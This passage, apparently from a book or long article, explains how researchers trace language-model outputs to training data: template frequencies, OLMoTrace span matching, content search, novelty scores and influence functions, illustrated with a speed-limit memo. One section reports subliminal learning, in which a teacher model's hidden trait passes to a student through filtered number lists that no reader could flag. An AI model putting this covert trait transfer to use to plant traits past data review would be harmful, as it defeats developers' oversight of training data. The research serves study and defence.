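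On average, 95% of the models' summaries of film reviews contained a six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written summaries. The gap depends heavily on the genre. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, which are formulaic, the figures were 88.3% for the models and 83.3% for the human reviewers.

To find out where the templates came from, the researchers studied OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word grammatical sequences in a sample of 10 billion tokens from its pretraining data. About 75% of the model's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model also learned the templates early, long before any post-training. Its first saved version, trained on 4 billion tokens, already predicted them much better than other sequences.

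So the model had learned most of these grammatical forms in pretraining. That does not explain why the finished model uses them so often. Any sequence that recurs in English prose is likely to appear in 10 billion tokens of it, and post-training could still have raised the frequency of forms the model already knew. Shaib and colleagues did not train a model on text with the templates removed. Their method also covers only grammar, so it would not detect the structure that the memo shares with planning documents. To count that structure, someone would have to label each sentence's role in the argument.

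### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

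Someone who read all 10,000 lists would find no mention of cats. A search for matching wording would also fail, and no list supports any statement about animals. Researchers can detect the dependence by training a second student on lists from a teacher without the instruction and comparing the two students.

The effect can be large, but it is sensitive to the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, with the same *system prompt* (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) in training and testing. When they left the system prompt out of the test, the figure after training was 12.9%.

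It also depended on the training method. Like the state media experiment, these studies mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of parameters *W*₀, the new matrix is

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the *rank* *r* limits how complex the change can be. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

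In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a list of numbers can transmit a fondness for cats. They trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector. This vector makes cats more likely in answers about animals and slightly changes which numbers come next, in ways peculiar to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the number choices can do so by acquiring nearly the same vector, which also gives it the fondness for cats. When the researchers reset the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

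This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the animal's vector directly to the original model did not change its stated preferences, and students did not pick up those preferences either. The account also suggests that the teacher and student must be closely related, because another model would represent cats by a different vector. In tests with Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, one model's vectors did not help it predict the other's number lists.

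Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that limit more widely, on small models that differ in known ways. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A close match between teacher and student therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary for it. Transfer also occurred when they trained all the parameters of a small model, which contradicts the claim that the effect is only an artefact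 of LoRA.

One of their experiments isolates a pattern that no single document contains. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Then they took lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. The new lists preserved only these frequencies from the teacher's lists, yet in small Pythia models they retained between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they retained only 5% to 36%, so other features of the lists must matter there. Where the frequencies do carry the preference, it can't be traced to any one list, because a frequency is a property of the whole collection.

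Other experiments extend the effect beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data. Adding the best single vector to the model reached only 48.8%, so one direction does not explain everything that transfers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own. An investigator who tested only for the teacher's preference could miss this shift. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when each student taught the next, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain.

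None of these experiments measured effects on arguments. A preference for wolves appears as a single word in an answer, while the memo's ranking of safety above travel time affects both its recommendation and its reasons. Such a ranking might pass between models in the same way, though this is a conjecture. If it can, a developer who trained the memo's model on another model's arithmetic exercises might have changed its advice on roads, and an investigator who looked only at documents about roads could not find the cause.

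### Telling pretraining from post-training

A political slant, like the memo's phased rollout, may come from post-training instead of the web, for instance if the developer chose example answers that avoid offending a government. This may apply to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Waight and colleagues found that its R1 model gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o for 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. In the later check, DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a comparatively small gap between the languages because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit*, designed for such cases, compares models within one language. This comparison still cannot isolate the cause of a difference, since DeepSeek may differ from OpenAI in pretraining text, filtering and post-training.

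An experimenter can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by varying one and holding the other fixed. To measure the effect of the 10,000 planning documents, the experimenter pretrains one model on text that includes them and another on text in which neutral documents of the same length replace them, then gives both models the same post-training. The difference in the share of memos that propose a trial period is the effect of the planning documents with that post-training. Comparing two kinds of post-training on the same pretrained model gives the effect of the later stage. The experimenter needs all four combinations of pretraining text and post-training because the effects may not add up. For example, if one kind of post-training rewards very short memos, trial periods may disappear from all of them, and the planning documents will seem to have no effect even though the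 model learned the pattern.

The state media experiment uses half of this design. Every version of Llama 2 received the same instruction training, so the differences between versions must come from the added Chinese text. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the instructions translated into Chinese. They did not try the far more extensive post-training that a commercial model receives, which might weaken or strengthen the slant, perhaps in only one language. If a company trains its model to give balanced political answers mainly in English, the Chinese answers will stay closer to the pretraining text, and post-training will cause part of the gap between the two languages. Waight and colleagues note that extensive fine-tuning could also remove the gap altogether, which would hide the influence of the pretraining text without removing it.

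Researchers can sometimes avoid retraining by examining a model before post-training, as Shaib and colleagues did with the saved versions of OLMo. A pattern already strong at that point cannot have originated in post-training. If the pattern appears only afterwards, post-training either taught it or brought out something the earlier model had learned but seldom used, and researchers need the four-way comparison again.

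Post-training can also pass on patterns that nobody could find by reading its data. In *on-policy distillation*, an increasingly common method, the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that an animal preference can still pass from teacher to student this way. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result when the teacher is only a judge that scores the student's attempts. Transfer was inconsistent across the 48 combinations of models, traits and texts, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between the judges' scores. Explaining a trait acquired this way would require the scores and the judge as well as the text. Outside researchers have none of these for a commercial model, and they usually have no copy of the model from before post-training.

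## Matching an argument to training documents

If a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for the words of a generated argument. This is the most direct method of training data attribution. It needs no retraining and can run while the reader waits. Because it finds matching text, its usefulness depends on how much a reader can learn about an argument from shared wording.

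The Allen Institute for AI offers such a search for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe it in *OLMoTrace*. After a user asks the model a question and turns on the tool, it highlights wording in the answer that it found in the training data. A side panel shows documents that contain this wording.

### How OLMoTrace works

The software takes five steps:

1. It splits the answer into tokens and finds every *maximal matching span*, which is a run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer run that also does. A span may not continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it may not begin or end inside a word.
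2. It keeps the most distinctive spans. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens in the training data, which gives the *span unigram probability*. From an answer of *L* tokens, it keeps the 0.05 × *L* spans (rounded up) with the lowest probability.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining span, choosing at random if more than ten contain it.
4. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and extracts from the same document into a single entry.
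5. It ranks the documents with BM25, the keyword ranking that Chang and colleagues compared with influence estimates. The query is the user's request together with the answer.

The measure in the second step favours long spans and rare words. Ten common tokens that each make up 1% of all text have a span probability of 10⁻²⁰. Five rare tokens that each occur once in 100,000 have a probability of 10⁻²⁵, so the shorter span ranks first. An early version of the tool kept the longest spans. Switching to span probability raised the average relevance of the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44, on a scale from 0 to 3. For an answer as short as the speed-limit memo, which has roughly 60 tokens, the tool would keep about three spans.

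### Finding the longest match with one lookup

The first step is the hardest because an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and the software cannot scan trillions of tokens for each one. OLMoTrace therefore uses *infini-gram*, a search engine for very large text collections. Its index is a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there.

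Suppose the entire training corpus is "lower speeds save lives and lower limits save fuel", and each word is one token. Sorting the text from each position onwards gives nine entries:

1. and lower limits save fuel
2. fuel
3. limits save fuel
4. lives and lower limits save fuel
5. lower limits save fuel
6. lower speeds save lives and lower limits save fuel
7. save fuel
8. save lives and lower limits save fuel
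9. speeds save lives and lower limits save fuel

A model trained on this corpus writes "lower speeds save fuel". The software searches the sorted list for the whole phrase. The phrase is missing, but the search ends where it would be, between entries 5 and 6. Because the list is sorted, no other entry can match more of the phrase's opening words than the better of these two. Entry 5 matches one word and entry 6 matches three, so the longest match from the first word is "lower speeds save". A simpler program would have searched for "lower", then "lower speeds", and so on until it found nothing.

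The software does the same from every other word of the answer, in parallel. "Speeds save fuel" would come just before entry 9, which gives the match "speeds save". "Save fuel" is entry 7 and "fuel" is entry 2. The software then drops every match that lies inside another, which leaves "lower speeds save" and "save fuel".

If both spans survived the second step, the fourth would merge them because they share the word "save". The reader would see "lower speeds save fuel" as one highlight, even though the corpus doesn't contain that phrase or connect lower speeds with fuel. This can happen with real data too. The corpus never contains the combined text of two overlapping maximal spans, since that text would then have been the maximal span. A reader has to open a document to find out whether it contains a whole highlighted passage.

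In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoid the problem with SimpleTrace, their own version of the procedure, which merges spans only if the joined text also occurs in the corpus. They had to rebuild the tool because they found only a wrapper for its search interface, although Liu and colleagues call it open-source. Their search index of Olmo 3's pretraining data fills 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build.

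For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. Liu and colleagues timed it on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. The first three steps, which need the most computation, took 4.46 seconds on average.

### What a match is worth

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the documents were about the right subject. They had GPT-4o score each one from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Of the top-five documents, 55% scored 2 or 3, so almost half were on a different or broader subject, or too vague to judge. A human expert rated only an earlier version of the tool, and scored it slightly higher than GPT-4o did (1.90 against 1.73 for the first document).

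Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents, however relevant, as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. In one of their examples, OLMo states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool finds pages with the same words and shows where they came from, so the user can judge whether those pages are reliable.

Liu and colleagues also describe shared wording as a heuristic for finding influential documents. That is plausible for a long, unusual passage, but models seldom produce one in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues gave three open models everyday or specialised sentences that were not in their training data, let them continue for up to 256 tokens, and searched the training data for matches. The longest match in a continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. At most 3 in 10,000 continuations were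 at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document. Without a prompt, the models often reproduced much more, but most of it was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the training data.

Short matches are also easy to find for text that no model wrote. To prepare their prompts, Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and discarded 826 because the whole sentence already occurred in Olmo 3's training data. Some may be there because a crawler copied the volunteers' website, and others because people often write the same short sentence. In either case, a tracing tool would highlight the sentence whether a person or a model had written it.

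### Tracing moral arguments

Most tests of matching use facts or open-ended text. Farid, Lin and colleagues applied matching to moral reasoning, which is closer to the memo, in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025). They gave OLMo-2-32B dilemmas such as whether a person has a valid excuse for no longer exercising with her trainer when the trainer is taking a break from overwork. The model wrote out its thought process, an explanation and a decision. They traced 26,382 responses in English and about 7,000 in five other languages.

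About 3.1% of the tokens in the English responses overlapped with the training text the search retrieved. Of these, 86% were in the thought process, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training data rather than reproducing memorised verdicts.

The difference between the fields is weak evidence for that conclusion. The decision is a short label, so it could contain few copied tokens even if the model copied every decision. Dividing the copied tokens in each field by the field's length would give a fairer comparison. The 3.1% also depends on the search settings, which capped span density at 0.05 and so excluded much of the ordinary phrasing that would have matched. Some of the remaining matches were phrases repeated from the prompt or boilerplate such as "Step 1:".

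The overlap was practically the same for correct and incorrect judgements, so the model did not seem to get dilemmas right by copying more. But it could copy little without abstracting, because a response that closely paraphrased one training document would also show hardly any overlap.

The retrieved documents show that a text can match an argument without supporting it. For English responses, the most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, a debate page about utilitarianism, and a pastor's blog post that compares abortion with the Holocaust. For Chinese responses, they included an architecture article about a restaurant and commentary on the video-game industry.

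Matching can at least reveal a connection with a stage of training. Post-training documents made up 2.8% of those retrieved for English responses but, by Liu and colleagues' count, only about 0.05% of the model's training documents. Their share of retrieved documents was much larger for Russian responses. Farid and colleagues suggest that post-training data contain explanations laid out like the model's own, so the matches may reflect how the model learned to present moral reasoning rather than where it learned the moral content. Matches for the memo's phased rollout could likewise reflect presentation rather than content.

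### One changed word breaks the match

A verbatim search treats a passage with a changed word in the middle as two shorter passages. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how such changes affect searches for program code. They cut fragments from files in a public dataset and replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, as a model might rename variables to suit a user's project. They then tested whether each search method could find the original among 100,000 snippets.

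They scored the methods by *mean reciprocal rank*. A method gets 1 for a fragment if it ranks the true source first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Its score is the average across fragments, expressed as a percentage. On 7-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 and the researchers' own method scored 10.5. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and their method scored 89.6.

A very short fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so OLMoTrace can match all of it. A longer fragment contains more information about its source but also more renamed variables, and each of these interrupts the match, leaving only short spans that many files share. The researchers' method first selects 100 candidates by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. It then compares *fingerprints*, short codes computed from overlapping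 strings of five characters. A renamed variable changes only the fingerprints of strings that include it.

These scores exaggerate the gap, because the OLMoTrace test used only fragments from the renaming procedure, while Gurioli and colleagues applied that procedure to their own method's fragments only half the time. Still, raising the chance of replacing each eligible name from 10% to 60% lowered their method's average score across all lengths only from 72.6 to 68.6. The fragments came from existing files, so the experiment measures how well each method recovers a known source, not how often models adapt one.

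Prose gives a writer far more freedom than code. "Slower traffic means fewer pedestrians killed or badly hurt" makes the same claim as the memo's second sentence but shares only the word "pedestrians" with it, so fingerprints would not connect the two. Searches that tolerate some substituted, added or missing words, such as SoftMatcha 2, which Barmina and colleagues mention, would probably fail too. Finding this paraphrase requires comparing the content of the sentences.

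### Searching for content

Comparing content introduces another kind of error, because a document can be about the right subject without containing the relevant fact. To measure how often search methods make this mistake, researchers need to know which documents contain the fact and that the model trained on them. To meet both conditions, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had three language models write encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events. They kept 3,537 articles after removing near-duplicates and those with titles that might refer to something real.

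Each article came with several variants. Some were paraphrases, and others placed the same facts in a new context. *Anti-documents* kept the topic, the name and much of the wording, but removed or altered the facts needed to answer questions about the article. For the memo, an anti-document would be a leaflet about 30 km/h streets that no longer mentions injuries.

The researchers continued pretraining nine open-weight models, ranging from about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on all of this text. They then asked the models five short questions about each article and used search methods to rank the documents by how well they supported each answer. The main measure was the percentage of answers for which the top ten documents included the original article or a variant with the same facts.

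The researchers compared eleven standard searches with a ranker they had trained for the task. The ranker used the text and the target model's internal activations as input. It learned from pairs of answers and correct documents, with anti-documents among the wrong choices, and the researchers tested it on articles they had left out of its training. They also disguised the questions in four ways to make the wording less helpful.

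| Form of the question | Best standard search (%) | Trained ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced according to a key | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect or in several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The comparison favored the standard searches, because the table uses the best of the eleven for each model and form of question. Searches based on word overlap did worst. On the two larger models that the paper reports in detail, MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many word sequences two texts share, found a correct document for at most 0.1% of answers. This is probably partly because an answer of a few words shares only a tiny proportion of its text with any article. The researchers did not test OLMoTrace.

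For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain questions, one embedding search found a correct document 4.3% of the time when it used the answer alone and 33.3% of the time when it also used the question. A generated argument is longer than these answers, which should help the search, but it also combines material that may come from many documents.

The experiment's task was easier than tracing a real argument. The search covered a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas OLMoTrace covers 3.2 billion documents. The facts existed nowhere else, so no unrelated web page could support the same answer. The ranker also needed examples of answers with known sources, and nobody has those for an ordinary pretraining corpus. Even so, on average the ranker failed to place a correct document in its top ten for almost half the answers.

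Success in this test means finding supporting text that the model has seen. It does not show which document taught the model the fact, because the model trained on both the original and its paraphrases, and the test counted any of them as correct. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier say that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

### Outputs with no similar training text

One can also search for *un-attributable* outputs, which resemble nothing in the training data. With verbatim search, missing matches are too common to show that an output is the model's own work. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 44.4% of the five-word-piece sequences in a set of ordinary questions never occur in a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. One of the missing sequences was the plain phrase "asked king to send him".

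A memorised phrase leaves little doubt about what comes next, so text that a model generates with high confidence might still be expected to match a training document. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested this in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, using Pythia-6.9B, whose training data are public. The *perplexity* of a token is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave it, so low perplexity means high confidence. The researchers had the model continue passages from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography, then collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9.

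Only 41% of these 4,701 runs occurred in the training data. The share was 67% for drugs and 25% for nuclear physics. About a fifth of the runs matched at least once but fewer than 50 times, few enough for a person to read the documents. The search may have missed some matches, because the model and the index split text into tokens differently. A word can also be easy to predict for reasons other than memory. Grammar may leave only one choice, or the phrase may have appeared earlier in the same text. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that 21% of the runs partly repeated the prompt.

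Paraphrase is another reason why an output may have no verbatim match, and Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, try to account for it. They define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the most similar document *d* in the training corpus *C*:

novelty(*y*) = min over *d* in *C* of [1 − cos(*φ*(*y*), *φ*(*d*))]

Here *φ* turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Under this definition, an output is novel only if its embedding is far from that of every document, regardless of its wording.

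The method has three stages. It first retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the output. It then cuts the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and compares each piece with those passages in more detail. Finally, it divides the similarity by the typical score of comparable human writing held out from the training corpus. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as the held-out human writing typically is, and a lower result means it is more novel.

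They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human-written document. Without a document to continue, the models stayed closer to their training data. Their correct answers to maths problems were closer to that data than their correct answers to general questions, presumably because there are fewer ways to write out a calculation. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally produced more novel text than the same models without it.

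The index behind that last result contained only pretraining text, so an answer that closely followed an example from instruction tuning would also have counted as novel. Novelty also doesn't make an answer better. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one SmolLM2 model without instruction tuning answered that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. The tuned version answered that gum can block the digestive system, which scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through. They also say that their scores describe groups of outputs and cannot establish where a particular text came from.

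### What matching could find in the memo

Suppose an OLMo model wrote the speed-limit memo and the clerk switched on OLMoTrace. The tool would most likely highlight "deaths and serious injuries" in the second sentence, since it is a standard phrase in road safety. It might also highlight part of the first sentence, perhaps "speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h", and "the council may wish to" in the third. It would keep about three spans and show up to thirty documents. Those with the road-safety phrase could include a careful study, a press release and the motorists' newsletter that disputes the claim.

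A content search could also find the same claim about pedestrians in different words, and planning documents that propose a trial near schools. But it could rank a leaflet about 30 km/h streets highly even if the leaflet gave no injury figures, which is the mistake that anti-documents test for. Someone would still have to read the results to see which support the memo.

Neither search can match the warrant about safety and travel time, because no words in the memo express it. If the councillor wrote it out and searched for it, she would probably find documents that support it and others that contradict it, but she would be tracing her own sentence. Other warrants would fit the memo equally well, such as that the council should avoid being blamed for accidents, and searching for that one would also turn up documents. She cannot learn from matching which of these warrants, if any, the model's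 recommendation depends on.

She could make better use of the index by searching for what the memo leaves out, such as reports of towns that lowered their limits and saw no change. A hit would give her a document to weigh against the memo, whether or not it had affected the model. If she found nothing, the reports might be missing from the training data, or they might use words she did not try.

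## Influence: how the output would change with different training data

A search can show that a road-safety leaflet shares a phrase with the speed-limit memo, but not whether the memo would have been different if the leaflet had been left out of the training data. That depends on what a model trained without the leaflet would produce, and nobody has trained one.

### Three choices that define the question

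Li and colleagues define the influence of a training example on a query *q* as the difference between two models:

influence = average of [*B*(*q*; *θ*′) − *B*(*q*; *θ*)]

Here *θ* are the parameters of the actual model, *θ*′ are those of the counterfactual model, and *B* is a number that measures the chosen behaviour. The other two choices, the change to the data and the training process, determine *θ*′. The formula takes an average because training is partly random.

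*B* is hard to choose for the memo because most methods need a number that varies smoothly with the parameters, and "Does the memo recommend 30 km/h?" has a yes-or-no answer. Researchers usually use the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a piece of text, so more probable text has a lower loss. But the recommended limit takes up only one or two of the memo's roughly 60 tokens, so the loss on the whole memo mostly measures wording. To study the recommendation, an investigator could instead measure how much more probable "30" is than "40" under the model at the point where the limit appears in the first sentence.

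A very small model shows how much the three choices matter. It has one parameter, *θ*, and predicts *θ* for every input. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number *z* is half the squared error, ½(*θ* − *z*)². The average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean of the data, which is 4. The query is a new number, 9, and its loss is ½(4 − 9)² = 12.5. How much does the training example 10 influence that loss?

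| Change to the data and training process | New estimate | Change in loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10 and retrain to the minimum | 2 | +12 |
| Add a second 10 and retrain to the minimum | 5.2 | −5.28 |
| Remove the 10 and take one small step (of size 0.1) from the finished model | 3.8 | +1.02 |

All three answers are exact. The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. Removing the 1 raises the estimate by 1, from 4 to 5, while removing the 3 raises it by only ⅓. But if we measure the loss on a query of 4.5, removing the 1 has no effect, because 4 and 5 are equally far from 4.5, while removing the 3 lowers the loss.

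Li and colleagues measured such disagreements in the clothing-image classifier mentioned earlier, which has a single best setting of its parameters. They compared rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings based on the raw score for the correct class and rankings based on the loss had a *τ* of 0.41. Removing each example produced a ranking similar to the one from giving it a tiny amount of extra weight (0.98), but less similar to the one from giving it a larger amount (0.77). The rankings after one training step and after full re-optimisation were almost unrelated (0.04).

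Switching the measure from loss to probability only reverses an exact ranking of examples, because the loss on a sentence always falls when its probability rises. With other changes of measure, two methods can disagree about which document mattered most to the memo without either being wrong. Li and colleagues call this *specification mismatch*, as distinct from *approximation error*, where a method poorly estimates the quantity it is meant to measure.

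### Deriving the influence function

The most direct way to measure influence is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means removing one document, training again, and comparing the results. Doing this for each of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take 3.2 billion training runs. The influence function, developed in statistics in the 1970s, replaces the retraining with calculus. It gives an example a little extra weight, *ε*, instead of removing it, and calculates how fast the trained parameters change as *ε* increases from zero.

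The calculation uses the *gradient* of a loss (written ∇), a list of slopes that give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. At the lowest point of the average loss, every slope is zero. The calculation also uses the *Hessian*, *H*, a table of how each slope changes as each parameter changes, which describes the curvature around that lowest point. The more steeply the loss curves upward there, the less a given push moves the parameters.

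Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the formula as follows:

1. Training finds the parameters *θ̂* that minimise *R*, the average loss over *n* examples. At that point, ∇*R*(*θ̂*) = 0.
2. Add *ε* times the loss on example *z*. At the new minimum, the slopes of the new total are zero, so ∇*R* + *ε*∇*L*(*z*) = 0.
3. If *ε* is small, the new minimum lies a short distance Δ from the old one. Over that distance, the slope of *R* grows from zero to about *H*Δ, while the slope of the loss on *z* hardly changes.
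4. Therefore *H*Δ + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*).

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the query gives the effect on the query:

change in query loss ≈ −*ε* ∇*L*(*q*, *θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ̂*)

The term on the right is the training example's push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the query's gradient converts that change into a change in loss. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*.

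For the four numbers, the slope of the loss on *z* is *θ* − *z* and the curvature is 1. At the estimate of 4, the slope is −6 for the training example 10 and −5 for the query 9. The formula gives −(−5) × 1 × (−6) = −30 for each unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 means *ε* = −¼, so the predicted change in the query's loss is 7.5, compared with a true change of 12.

The estimate falls further than the formula predicts, which accounts for 3.375 of the missing 4.5. The formula predicts a fall of 1.5, to 2.5, but removing the 10 reduces the total weight of the data, and therefore the curvature, to three-quarters, so the estimate falls by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2. The other 1.125 arises because the formula treats the query loss as a straight line, although it gets steeper as the estimate moves away from 9.

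The gap between the predicted and actual change almost disappears when each example is a tiny part of the data. If each of the four numbers occurs 1,000 times, removing a single 10 raises the query loss by 0.007503, and the formula predicts 0.0075. But removing all thousand 10s raises it by 12, while the thousand individual predictions add up to only 7.5. So a method can predict the effect of removing any one document almost exactly and still be far off for the whole group.

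### What the formula means for a language model

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of a language model, because many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and in either case the formula has no clear meaning.

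Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replace the Hessian with a substitute that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its curvature in every direction (*damping*). This makes the calculation possible, but the result approximates a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute that function exactly for a document, one would start from the finished model and adjust it to predict the document slightly better or worse, with penalties for changing its other outputs or moving its parameters far.

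For the road-safety institute's report, an influence function estimates how the memo would change if someone made the finished model slightly worse at predicting the report and otherwise changed it as little as possible. This is different from training the model without the report from the start. If training on the report early on changed how the model represents traffic in general, the estimate could miss that effect. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such large reorganisations during training.

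### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. An older method, LiSSA, avoids writing the matrix down and approximates the answer through repeated corrections. But it often needs thousands of rounds, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

**Gradient similarity** multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient, entry by entry, and sums the results, omitting the Hessian. Li and colleagues show that this approximates the effect of one small training step on the example, starting from the finished model. It requires one gradient for the query and one for each candidate document. It can reverse the full formula's ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1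 along the second. Document A has the gradient (10, 0), document B has (0, 1), and the query has (1, 1). Gradient similarity scores A at 10 and B at 1. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 1, so B ranks first.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the curvature by ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, each parameter's gradient is the product of one of the layer's inputs and the gradient at one of its outputs. EK-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, so it can replace one huge matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 2.56 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small ones have 32 million in total. A final correction uses gradients computed from data to adjust the amount of curvature along each of the approximation's main directions.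 Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to their multilayer perceptron layers.

Software has to estimate this curvature only once per model, but it also has to compute the gradient of every candidate document, which takes more computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the pretraining data for a single query would take about as much computation as pretraining. They therefore ranked a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A sample that size would be 0.04% of the general text used to train Olmo 3, so it probably wouldn't include the document that most influenced the memo.

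Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation needed by processing dozens of queries in one pass over the documents. They also tried selecting candidates by keyword before computing any gradients. That filter takes little compute but, like text matching, it can miss an influential document that shares no distinctive words with the output.

**TrackStar**, which Chang and colleagues used to search for the sources of simple facts, compresses the gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as approximating the Hessian from randomly projected gradients. A random projection replaces a gradient of billions of numbers with a much shorter list, whose entries each mix the original numbers in random proportions. This adds some error, but gradients that point in similar directions still produce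 fairly similar lists. TrackStar needs a gradient for every passage, but software can store the short lists and compare them with later queries.

### Following the whole training run

All of these methods examine the finished model, which contains no record of when it was trained on a document. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and is trained once on each of its four numbers, moving halfway towards each in turn. If the 10 comes first, followed by 1, 2 and 3, the final estimate is 2.75. If the 10 comes last, it is 6.06. Without the 10, it is 2.125 either way. Removing the same example therefore lowers the estimate by 0.625 or by 3.94, depending only on where it came in the training order.

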